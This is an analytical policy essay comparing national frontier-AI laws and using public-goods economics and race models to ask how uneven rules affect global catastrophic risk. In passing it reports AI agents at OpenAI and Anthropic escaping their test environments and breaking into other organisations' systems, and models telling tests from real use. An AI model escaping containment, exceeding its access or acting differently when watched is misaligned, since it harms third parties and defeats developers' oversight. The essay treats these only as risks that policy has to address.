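# How uneven national rules on frontier AI affect global catastrophic risk

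## What national AI rules cover and where they differ

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. A single model can write software, answer questions about virology and draft a contract. Developers increasingly sell these models as AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the models, and people in almost every country use them. Governments regulate frontier AI separately, some through binding law and some hardly at all.

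Much national AI regulation aims to reduce global catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of severe harm to people across much of the world. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, for the first AI safety summit, agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature". They also commissioned a recurring scientific review. Its second edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into law. It also found that testing before release had become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use. This is a problem across borders, because countries that import a model are exposed to any risks the tests missed.

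### Three routes to catastrophe, four places to regulate

The most familiar route to harm on that scale is misuse, in which someone uses a model to help make a biological weapon or run a large cyberattack, and the pathogen or malware then spreads across borders. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. State-associated groups were already using AI tools in cyber operations.

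Loss of control happens when an AI system pursues something its developer did not intend and nobody can easily stop it. It does not require a malicious person. In small cases in the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. A catastrophic case would require much more capability and persistence.

The remaining route is conflict between states. A government might attack a rival that seems close to a decisive lead in AI, or automated military systems might escalate a crisis faster than officials can follow. This route gets the least attention in the regulatory literature. The *International AI Safety Report* has chapters on cyberattacks, on biological and chemical risks and on loss of control, but none on war.

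Which of these routes a rule can reach depends on when it applies in the life of a model.

A rule on training applies while the developer is still building the model. In principle it can address all three routes, since nobody can misuse, lose control of or fight over a model that does not exist. It is also the least targeted kind of rule, because neither the developer nor the regulator yet knows exactly what the model will be able to do. None of the jurisdictions compared below requires a licence to train. They mostly use the amount of training as a threshold that triggers later duties.

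A rule on public release applies when the developer first offers the model to outsiders. That is early enough to address misuse by the public, who have no access to the model before then. It is too late if the model escapes during testing or a foreign intelligence service steals it from the company's servers before release.

During internal use, a company runs a model for its own purposes without selling it, sometimes for months. Staff and agents use the model to write code and do research, often with wider permissions than any customer would have. Rules on internal use can address loss of control, theft and misuse by insiders.

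Rules on customer use apply to whoever uses the model, such as a hospital, bank or private person. They can require identity checks or human oversight, or ban certain applications. They work against misuse when the provider can see what its customers do, and they can limit the damage when a model used in a power grid fails. They work much less well for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

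Conflict between states mostly falls outside all four. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and South Korea's law has a similar exclusion. Even without these exclusions, a government would be unlikely to fine its own military. Limits on training could slow an arms race if rival governments agreed to them and could verify each other's compliance, but a domestic law cannot create that agreement.

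### The rules side by side

Many of these laws set their threshold by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. These numbers are so large that they are written as powers of ten, so raising the exponent by one means ten times as much computing. The incident deadlines for the EU and the American states come from the comparison in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers the period to June 2026.

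| Law or policy | Threshold | Main duties | Incident deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act**, general-purpose models (enforceable since 2 August 2026) | 10²³ operations for basic duties; 10²⁵, or designation by the AI Office, for the full set | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | 2 to 15 days by severity, under the code of practice | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; withdrawal or recall |
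| **US federal policy**, Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Classified test of cyber capability | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | None | None |
| **California SB 53** (in force since 1 January 2026) | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million annual revenue for the full duties | Publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risk including from internal use, protect whistleblowers | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Up to $1 million per violation |
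| **New York RAISE Act** (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, register with the state | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| **Illinois SB 315** (from the start of 2027) | Large frontier developers, on the California and New York pattern | As in California, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Civil penalties |
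| **China**, generative AI measures (since August 2023) | Public services able to sway opinion; no compute threshold | Security assessment and filing with the authorities, control of content | 1 to 4 hours for larger cybersecurity incidents, under separate rules | Suspension of the service; fines under cybersecurity and data laws |
| **South Korea**, AI Basic Act (since 22 January 2026) | 10²⁶ operations, with further criteria | Assess and reduce risks over the model's life, run a system for handling incidents | No fixed deadline | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period |

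The EU's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. A simplification package amending it, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the package postponed most duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure to December 2027, and to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. It left the duties on makers of general-purpose models unchanged and widened the remit of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

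A few days later, on 2 August, the Commission's power to enforce those duties took effect. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require measures to reduce risk, impose fines, and have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in sales, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

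The AI Office has a small staff to use these powers. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that it had 145 people, with 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. A voluntary code of practice sets out in detail how companies can comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it; X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies outside the code must still obey the Act and show their compliance another way. The office started quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

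### The gap before release

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the duties to evaluate, secure and report all apply to a provider that places a model on the EU market. A model still in testing, which its developer may never release, arguably triggers none of them. The OpenAI agent that broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face was in testing at the time.

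It is now an open legal question whether the gap is that wide. Lawyers cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) thought the research exemption exempted testing from the rules. The Commission seems less sure. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, possibly on the theory that the incidents were a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Officially, it had only asked questions and was reading the answers. The duty to notify the Commission gives its position some support, because that duty begins when a provider knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. If that duty can apply before release, the exemption cannot be total. But a duty to notify is much narrower than a duty to contain the model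 during testing.

China's measures have the same gap. They apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to that public. Their security assessment mainly covers what a chatbot will produce on politics, discrimination or personal data. A government-backed framework from September 2025 discusses weapons and loss of control, but only as guidance.

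The American state laws are narrower than the EU's in most respects, but they go further in covering how companies develop and use AI internally. California counts later rounds of training towards a model's compute total and requires its largest developers to assess catastrophic risk from their own internal use. Illinois names development itself among the activities it covers. Huxiu cautions that the core disclosure duties in these laws still apply to deployment, so the laws control what happens inside the lab only indirectly, through the internal-use assessments and audits. Still, California's law covers an agent loose inside a company's own network more clearly than the EU's rules do.

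### Washington and the states

The US federal government has no frontier AI statute. Its main instrument is *Executive Order 14409*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, agencies run a classified test of a model's cyber abilities, and developers of models above a secret threshold may give the government access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, as quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The White House finished the testing framework in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still unpublished.

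The framework may not be voluntary in practice. In June a federal export directive cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models, and later that month OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, who called the arrangement a system of "soft compliance" in which a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. The government therefore has considerable power over releases, but other countries and the companies themselves have very little idea what will lead it to intervene. The framework also excludes open-weight models, and its test concerns cyber ability, so it is not designed to catch a model that is dangerous mainly in biology.

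The three state laws are very similar. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the differences between the New York and California texts minor but meaningful, and puts more emphasis on the convergence. For example, a developer that discovers a serious but not immediately life-threatening incident must report it to New York within 72 hours but to California within 15 days. New York's legislators also removed whistleblower protection from their final text, but California's law includes it.

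The states differ more on third-party evaluation. According to CSIS, a requirement for it was added to the California and New York bills but removed under industry opposition, so both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois kept the requirement. In Europe, the code of practice calls for external evaluation but lets a company skip it if the model is similar to one already considered safe or if the company cannot find a suitable evaluator.

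The same few companies fall under all three state laws, so they may follow the strictest one nationwide. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) and George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center both raise the prospect of a de facto national standard. The federal government might also block the state laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House has asked Congress for a light national framework that would override them.

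### Who falls under the thresholds, and for what harm

The EU applies its full duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, while the thresholds in California, New York and South Korea are 10²⁶. In May 2026, CSIS checked estimates by the research group Epoch AI and found about eighteen tracked models above the EU threshold. Three of them, from two developers, were also above 10²⁶ (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5). The real numbers are probably higher, because companies rarely publish their training compute and outsiders have to estimate it.

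The revenue test also narrows the American laws, because a lab with little income could train a very capable model and escape most of the duties. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a related worry in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a much stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. He wrote that smaller models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones the bill targeted. The EU partly addresses this by letting its AI Office designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. California considered but dropped a weaker version, in which its attorney general would have had to go back to the legislature for each extension.

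The laws also define the harm differently. All three American state laws cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes that a model commits with little human involvement and, now, loss of control. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* quotes the California law's wording for loss of control: a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". In California a risk counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The EU's code adds societal risks such as large-scale manipulation, and a single death can trigger its reporting duty.

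None of these thresholds is high enough to mark a global catastrophe, since a bad motorway pile-up can injure 50 people. Low thresholds make sense for reporting, because regulators want to hear about the small events that come before large ones. But none of these legislatures has specified how much more careful a developer must be when the possible harm is a pandemic rather than a billion-dollar outage, or when most of the victims would live abroad.

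### How few countries can reach development

These differences matter more because frontier development is heavily concentrated in the United States and China. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Epoch AI found that the United States hosted about 75 percent of the performance of the large AI computing clusters in its catalogue, and China about 15 percent. The catalogue covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world total, so the shares are rough, but no plausible correction would put a third country near the top. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025) counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from all of Europe.

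China is second to the United States. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. This average is a weak guide to future gaps, particularly when American chip controls are widening the gap and Chinese engineering is narrowing it. But it does suggest that within about a year, Chinese labs will probably be able to do whatever American labs can do today.

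Countries divide into producer states, which host frontier developers, and dependent states, which rely on models made elsewhere. Only a producer state can send inspectors into the lab or enforce an order to stop a training run. A dependent state has to regulate how models are released and used, and its leverage is roughly the value of its market. The EU has written the most demanding law but hosts very little frontier development. Its main home-grown developer is France's Mistral, so it is close to being a dependent state with a very large market. The United States could regulate most of the world's frontier computing with one statute but has so far preferred a voluntary scheme. California is somewhere in between, since it is a single US state but home to several of the leading companies.

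International commitments have not closed this gap. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, the two main producer states, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. OpenAI's and Anthropic's signatures may matter more than most of the governments', because those two companies can change how they test.

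### Accident and design

National rules are uneven when they differ in strictness because each country legislates separately, without a common design. They differ from differentiated controls, which are rules that someone deliberately makes stricter for some models, developers, users or countries than for others.

The incident-reporting deadlines in New York and California are an example of uneven rules. New York's is twelve days shorter, but no one concluded that New Yorkers need to hear about an AI accident sooner. The rules are also uneven for a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, whose developer has the full set of duties in the EU and few or none in California. Even the similarities between these laws owe little to joint planning. CSIS attributes them to the same experts, companies and campaign groups taking part in each process. Yoshua Bengio, for instance, backed California's vetoed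 bill and then chaired a working group on the EU code.

The EU's two tiers are differentiated controls, because legislators judged that more capable models warrant more scrutiny. California's revenue floor deliberately spares small developers, and the June export directive deliberately distinguished Americans from everyone else. Any of these choices may be unwise, but each has a reason that a critic can examine and a government can revise.

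A rule can have effects abroad that its makers did not intend. California's revenue floor is a choice about the state's start-ups, but it can also exempt a powerful model from a low-revenue foreign lab. Nobody chose that exemption, and the people exposed to the model may live under a government that had no say in where the floor was set. We can therefore learn very little from the mere fact that two countries' rules differ. If the country with the weakest rules endangers everyone else, that is a reason to raise its standards where the danger is, but not yet a reason to give every model, developer and country the same rules.

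## Whether the least careful country sets the risk for everyone

If one lax country can endanger everybody, a strict country may be wasting its effort. That depends on how countries' efforts combine. Economists worked out much of the relevant theory decades ago, for problems such as smallpox and the defence of Western Europe.

A public good, such as clean air, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can be kept from using. A low risk of AI catastrophe has both properties. If an American safety rule prevents a pandemic, it also protects Bolivians, even though Bolivia contributed nothing. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the world will get too little safety because each company or country bears the full cost of its precautions but gets only part of the benefit. The paper was led from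 Oxford, with co-authors in China and the United States.

A national government can fix this by taxing people or ordering firms to comply, but nobody can do the same to states. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), concluded that arrangements between states have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each government must find it worthwhile to comply.

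### Weakest link, sum and best effort

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that sometimes the smallest contribution sets the amount for everyone, and sometimes only the largest counts. Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), sorted global public goods into the same three types. The examples below are from that book, as Anomaly's *Book Review* (2009) describes it. In the formulas, x₁ to xₙ are the countries' efforts and X is the protection they all get.

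| How efforts combine | Formula | Example | X if three countries put in 2, 5 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Protecting the ozone layer | 16 |
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, …, xₙ) | Eradicating polio | 2 |
| Best single effort | X = max(x₁, …, xₙ) | Diverting an asteroid | 9 |

Many real problems fall between the sum and the weakest link. In a short correction to the article, Hirshleifer (1985) gave a formula for these cases, which ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight, and adds them up. The result is the plain sum if every weight is one, and the weakest link if the smallest contribution has a weight of one and the rest have zero. With weights in between, the least careful country matters more than the others but does not determine the outcome alone.

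Hirshleifer found that a country gains little by free riding in a weakest-link problem, because cutting its effort below everyone else's cuts its own protection by the same amount. This is nearly the opposite of what people often mean by "weakest link", which is that a problem is hopeless. Free riding is worst when protection depends on the best single effort, as with asteroid defence, because every country hopes another will pay. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions with people contributing in turn, and the results strongly confirmed them.

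This is less reassuring when nobody knows how much effort is enough. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, ran laboratory games in which a group had to reach a threshold without knowing exactly where it was. The uncertainty was especially damaging under the weakest-link rule, because the other players could not make up for one low contributor. The games were not about AI, but Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that frontier AI has the same weakness. Companies and governments disagree about where unacceptable risk begins and do not know how the others would respond to a warning sign.

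### Sorting the routes to catastrophe

**An engineered pandemic** is the closest of the AI risks to a weakest-link problem. An attacker who wants a model's help needs only one that will give it, even if all the others refuse. The pathogen then spreads regardless of where the attacker found help. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods puts defence against bioterrorism in this category. Since no country can rely on the others to stop an attack, each is likely to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage at home, for example by stockpiling vaccines. The comparison is imperfect because attackers also need materials and laboratory skill, and some will give up before they find a model that will help.

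**A large cyberattack** starts the same way, with the attacker choosing whichever model refuses least, but the targets can protect themselves. A hospital that fixes its software is safer whatever the rules in the country where the model was made, so much of the benefit goes to whoever pays for the protection. The rest of the benefit is closer to the sum of many defenders' efforts, though badly defended systems matter more because an attack can spread through them.

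**Loss of control** is a weakest-link problem among developers more than among countries. Each company that trains a frontier model has to contain it, and a country without such a company has no such model to contain. The weakest developer is not necessarily in the place with the weakest law. The agents that escaped in the summer of 2026 belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in California, which has one of the stricter laws in the United States. Once a system has escaped, the response depends on the combined efforts of everyone who can detect it or shut it out.

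**War between AI powers** does not fit any of the three formulas well. Peace resembles a weakest-link good because one aggressor can start a war, but a government's restraint also affects its rival, which may hold back too or take advantage. This risk belongs under what Barrett calls "mutual restraint", meaning agreements about what states should not do, which he covers in a separate chapter.

**Defensive research** is close to a best-single-effort problem. An American charity, the March of Dimes, funded the research behind both polio vaccines, and the whole world has used them. Similarly, somebody only has to invent a reliable test for deception in AI models once. Blomquist and colleagues put advances in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) in this group. But they note that safety research often makes models more capable too, so the country that makes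 an advance first may keep it to itself.

One good laboratory may be enough to invent a safeguard for everyone, but every developer whose model could cause the harm has to adopt it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

### A world of three countries

The difference between a weakest link and a sum is easier to see with numbers. The ones here are invented for illustration. Suppose that two careful countries each have a 1 percent chance per year of causing a global disaster, and a careless country has a 4 percent chance. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

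1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.96) = 5.91 percent.

If both careful countries halve their risk, the total falls to 4.96 percent. If only the careless country halves its risk, the total falls to 3.95 percent. The careless country is clearly the best place to start, since halving its risk does about twice as much good as halving the risk in both of the others. But the careful countries can still remove about a sixth of the world's risk on their own, which lengthens the average wait for a disaster from about 17 years to about 20.

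For small risks, the formula roughly adds up each country's risk (1 + 1 + 4 = 6), so removing a percentage point in any country lowers the total by nearly the same amount. The careless country matters most because it has more risk to remove.

Under the weakest-link formula, the world's risk would instead be the careless country's 4 percent, and nothing the careful countries did would change it. The next table shows when that happens.

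| Assumption | Risk at the start | Both careful countries halve theirs | The careless country halves its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disasters are independent | 5.91% | 4.96% | 3.95% |
| Careful countries fail only in years when the careless one fails too | 4.00% | 4.00% | 2.00% |
| Only the careful countries are near the frontier | 1.99% | 1.00% | 1.99% |
| Only the careless country is near the frontier | 4.00% | 4.00% | 2.00% |
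| Independent, but the careless country's risk is 90% | 90.20% | 90.10% | 46.09% |

It is generous to assume that countries' failures are independent. Frontier developers use similar methods and tests, so a flaw that one of them misses may well be missed by all. In the extreme case, the careful countries fail only when the careless one does, and the total risk equals the careless country's risk, as in a true weakest-link problem.

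It also matters where a shared flaw comes from. Suppose all three countries use a model made in one of the careful countries. A flaw in this model accounts for the entire 1 percent risk in both careful countries, and the careless country adds risk of its own that brings its total to 4 percent. The world's risk is again 4 percent. But if the country that made the model halves the risk from the flaw, the world's risk falls to about 3.5 percent, because the fix also protects the careless country. One careful country can now reduce the world's risk alone, even though the failures overlap as completely as before. Whether a national rule helps therefore depends on which country can fix the shared flaw.

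The two rows about the frontier have opposite policy implications. If the careless country is years behind, its bad laws do not matter yet, and the careful countries can halve the world's risk by themselves. If the careless country is the only one at the frontier, the rules other countries set for their own laboratories do not change the risk. The European Union is uncomfortably close to the position of these other countries, except that it has market leverage.

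This assumes that the careless country's risk stays the same when the others tighten their rules. It might rise if developers move there or its government sees a chance to get ahead. In the independent case, it would have to rise from 4 percent to almost 5 percent to cancel the careful countries' gains, which is a large increase but not an absurd one.

### The argument that acting alone is useless

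Politicians usually object to strict national rules on competitive grounds. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, notes that opponents frequently answer calls to slow AI development by warning that a rival would win. A separate argument would apply even to a country that did not mind losing the race. It goes like this:

1. A catastrophe that begins in one country can harm all the others.
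2. A national law binds only the developers it can reach.
3. At least one country with capable developers will remain lax.
4. One lax country is enough to cause a catastrophe.
5. Therefore strict rules elsewhere do not change the world's risk.
6. Strict rules are costly, so a country that adopts them alone pays for nothing.

The first premise is true of a pandemic and partly true of the other routes. The second is roughly right, although if a country has a large market, its rules can also bind foreign companies that want to sell there. The third will very likely hold for the next few years.

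The argument fails between the fourth step and the fifth because "enough" has two meanings. It is true that a lax country *could* cause a catastrophe without anyone's help, but the fifth step requires that it *will* cause one, which nobody knows. Risk is a probability, so stricter rules in other countries can still reduce it, just as a town becomes safer when all but one of its drunk drivers sober up. On this view, even weak rules can help a little. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, an essay on an online forum, argues that mandatory safety tests can do little about misaligned AI but have a small chance of catching a catastrophic problem in time.

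National rules can also spread. Blomquist and colleagues note that nuclear safety developed mainly through national regulation. The Three Mile Island accident, for example, led to reforms in the United States before it contributed to international standards. The American reforms were therefore useful even though other countries had reactors too.

The concentration of frontier AI development weakens the third and fourth premises. The United States and China do nearly all of this work, so most countries cannot currently cause an AI catastrophe through their own developers, however lax they are. The risk therefore depends mainly on how careful those two countries are.

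An agreement is also easier to enforce between two countries than among many. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods uses the example of the United States and Canada cleaning up the Great Lakes. Each country can threaten to stop cutting its pollution if the other does, and under certain conditions that threat is credible. The threat is weaker among many countries, because those that stop cooperating to punish one cheat lose the benefits of cooperating with all the rest. The United States and China have some common ground to build on. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, identifies testing before public release as the two governments' strongest point of agreement.

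Canada can measure the pollution in a lake, but it is much harder to see what happens in a foreign data centre. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that a country might sign a safety agreement and secretly continue developing AI through classified programmes or private companies.

The concentration of frontier AI development in a few countries is also less reassuring than it seems, because the world's largest AI producer has no binding federal law on frontier AI. The argument that lax rules matter little in countries far from the frontier implies that they matter greatly in countries at the frontier.

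**Large countries may gain enough to act alone.** In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would benefit from providing a public good even if it had to pay the whole cost. For countries, the condition is B₁ > C, where B₁ is the benefit to the country that gains most and C is the full cost.

In another invented example, a catastrophe would cost a large country $10 trillion, and the country's own safety rules would reduce the yearly probability by half a percentage point. The rules are worth $50 billion a year to that country alone. If they cost $10 billion, it should adopt them even if no other government does anything. A small country with $50 billion to lose would value the same reduction at $250 million and would sensibly wait for others to act.

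Under Olson's idea, a country can rationally act alone and still do too little. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) applies the same reasoning to NATO. In its model, a large ally stops spending when more defence is no longer worth the cost to itself, regardless of the benefit to its allies, and a small ally may then spend nothing. The large ally bears more than its share of the burden, and the alliance still has too little defence. In 1964, larger NATO members generally spent a larger share of their national product on defence, though there were exceptions such as Portugal. The United States spent 9 percent, Denmark 3.3 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent.

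The United States has not passed a strict law on AI, even though this argument suggests it has much to gain from one. Its officials may think the probability of catastrophe is tiny. They may also count falling behind China as part of C, which could raise the cost far above $10 billion. Or each large country may be waiting for the other to act, which Olson thought conceivable but unlikely to last. Blomquist and colleagues accept that great powers may supply safety out of self-interest, but add that uncoordinated decisions by those powers could intensify the race. Olson's condition therefore cannot be checked for AI without knowing how rivals respond.

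A small coalition of countries could benefit from its own efforts to reduce AI risk, even where no single country would benefit from acting alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that a subgroup may benefit even if only its own members contribute. The members then have to stop each other from free riding, and they may resent the outsiders who benefit without contributing.

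### Where one lax country still decides the outcome

These replies work best while risks are small, independent and confined to a few countries. They will become weaker if dangerous capabilities spread.

A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous even if it is three generations behind the best, because the skill needed to make a pathogen does not rise as models improve. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that better algorithms keep lowering the threshold for dangerous capability, so restrictions on hardware only delay it. Chinese models have trailed the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, a lag that offers no protection once the frontier is more than seven months past the point of danger. If a developer anywhere releases a dangerous model for download, strict rules on everyone else's models will do little to keep it from an attacker.

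As more countries pass that point, each one has less influence on the total risk. If twenty countries each have an independent 1 percent risk of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is about 18.2 percent. If one country halves its risk, the total falls only to 17.8 percent. That is nearly the same half a percentage point the country would have removed in a safer world, but it is a very small share of the total risk here.

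One country can account for almost all of the global risk if disaster there is close to certain. In the last row of the table, the careful countries' efforts reduce the total risk by only a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody has shown that any country is in that position today. Biological misuse is the easiest case to imagine, because a great many people could have access to a capable model without safeguards, and one successful attack would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

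Even if the least careful country sets the risk for everyone, the usual remedy for a weakest link is to strengthen it rather than give up. Rich countries had already eliminated smallpox at home when the campaign to eradicate it began, but they still had to vaccinate in case it came back. According to Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, eradication saved the United States about $150 million a year, while international assistance to the whole campaign came to $98 million. The United States could have paid for all of that assistance and recovered the money within a year. Yet countries still contributed little voluntarily, and the campaign only narrowly succeeded.

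The comparison supports focusing help and pressure on the countries with dangerous gaps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also calls for attention to cross-border gaps, without insisting on identical regulation.

But the countries where smallpox remained were mostly poor and wanted to be rid of it. The weakest link in frontier AI may be a rich country that could easily regulate but prefers not to. Olson argued that if a group needs every member, any one of them can hold out for a bribe, and the others may then try the same thing. A government that expects payment for tightening its AI rules therefore has a reason to keep them loose until the offer arrives.

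## How strict rules in one country change a race with others

If countries are racing to build something first, a rule that slows one of them changes what the others must do to win. It is therefore doubtful that the careless country in the three-country example would keep taking the same risk after its neighbours tightened their rules, as we assumed earlier. Several small mathematical models of such races show which facts decide whether one country's strict rule makes the world safer, though they cannot predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

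### A race in which carelessness buys speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins, where

score = c − s.

The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions matter, because the race ends once someone wins.

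A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The larger μ is, the less a team can gain by skimping on safety.

Each team picks the safety level that suits it best given what the others pick, which is what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's choice depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. Suppose the leader runs at safety s. The runner-up could just overtake it by running at s − Δ, and winning that way would be worth s − Δ. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal when

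s = Δ / e,

so that is as careful as the leader can afford to be, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a big lead or a friendly rival can be very careful. A team that is level with a bitter rival takes almost no precautions.

The paper also solves the race for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that do not even know that. With μ = 1.5, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

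| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams don't know their own capability or their rivals'. Teams that know they are weak skimp on safety to have any chance of winning, and teams that know a rival is close do so to stay ahead. Adding competitors usually increases the danger. It reduces the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because a weak team that skimps on safety is then less likely to win.

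### What a safety floor does to the leader

Armstrong and colleagues left regulators out of their model, but a safety floor is easy to add as a minimum safety level s that a country imposes on its own developers.

Suppose country A's developer has a capability of 1.0. Country B's has a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.4, so its score, capability minus safety, is 0.3. A can win with a safety level just under 0.7, which leaves a risk of about 30 percent. With an enmity of 3/7, neither side would want to change its safety level. The table shows what happens when A's government imposes a safety floor of 0.8, first with this B and then with a much weaker one.

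| Situation | Winner | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| B has 0.7, no floor | A | Just under 0.7 | 30% |
| B has 0.7, floor of 0.8 on A, B stays at 0.4 | B | 0.4 | 60% |
| The same, but B is as careful as it can be while still winning | B | Just under 0.5 | 50% |
| B has 0.7, floor of 0.8 on both | A | 0.8 or more | 20% or less |
| B has 0.4, no floor, A cuts safety for profit | A | 0.5 | 50% |
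| B has 0.4, floor of 0.8 on A | A | 0.8 | 20% |

In the second row, the floor limits A's score to 0.2, and B wins the race. A was already as careful as its lead allowed, and the law required more. The same floor on both countries works well, because B can then score no more than −0.1 and A no longer has to worry that B will win by being less careful.

The last two rows go beyond the original model by assuming that A would cut its safety to 0.5 to make more money, since real companies have investors and payrolls. In the original model, a leader this far ahead of a moderately hostile rival would choose complete safety without being required to. Under the new assumption, the floor more than halves the risk and A still wins. B could win only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, and under the model's payoffs it would want to do that only if its enmity were above 0.75.

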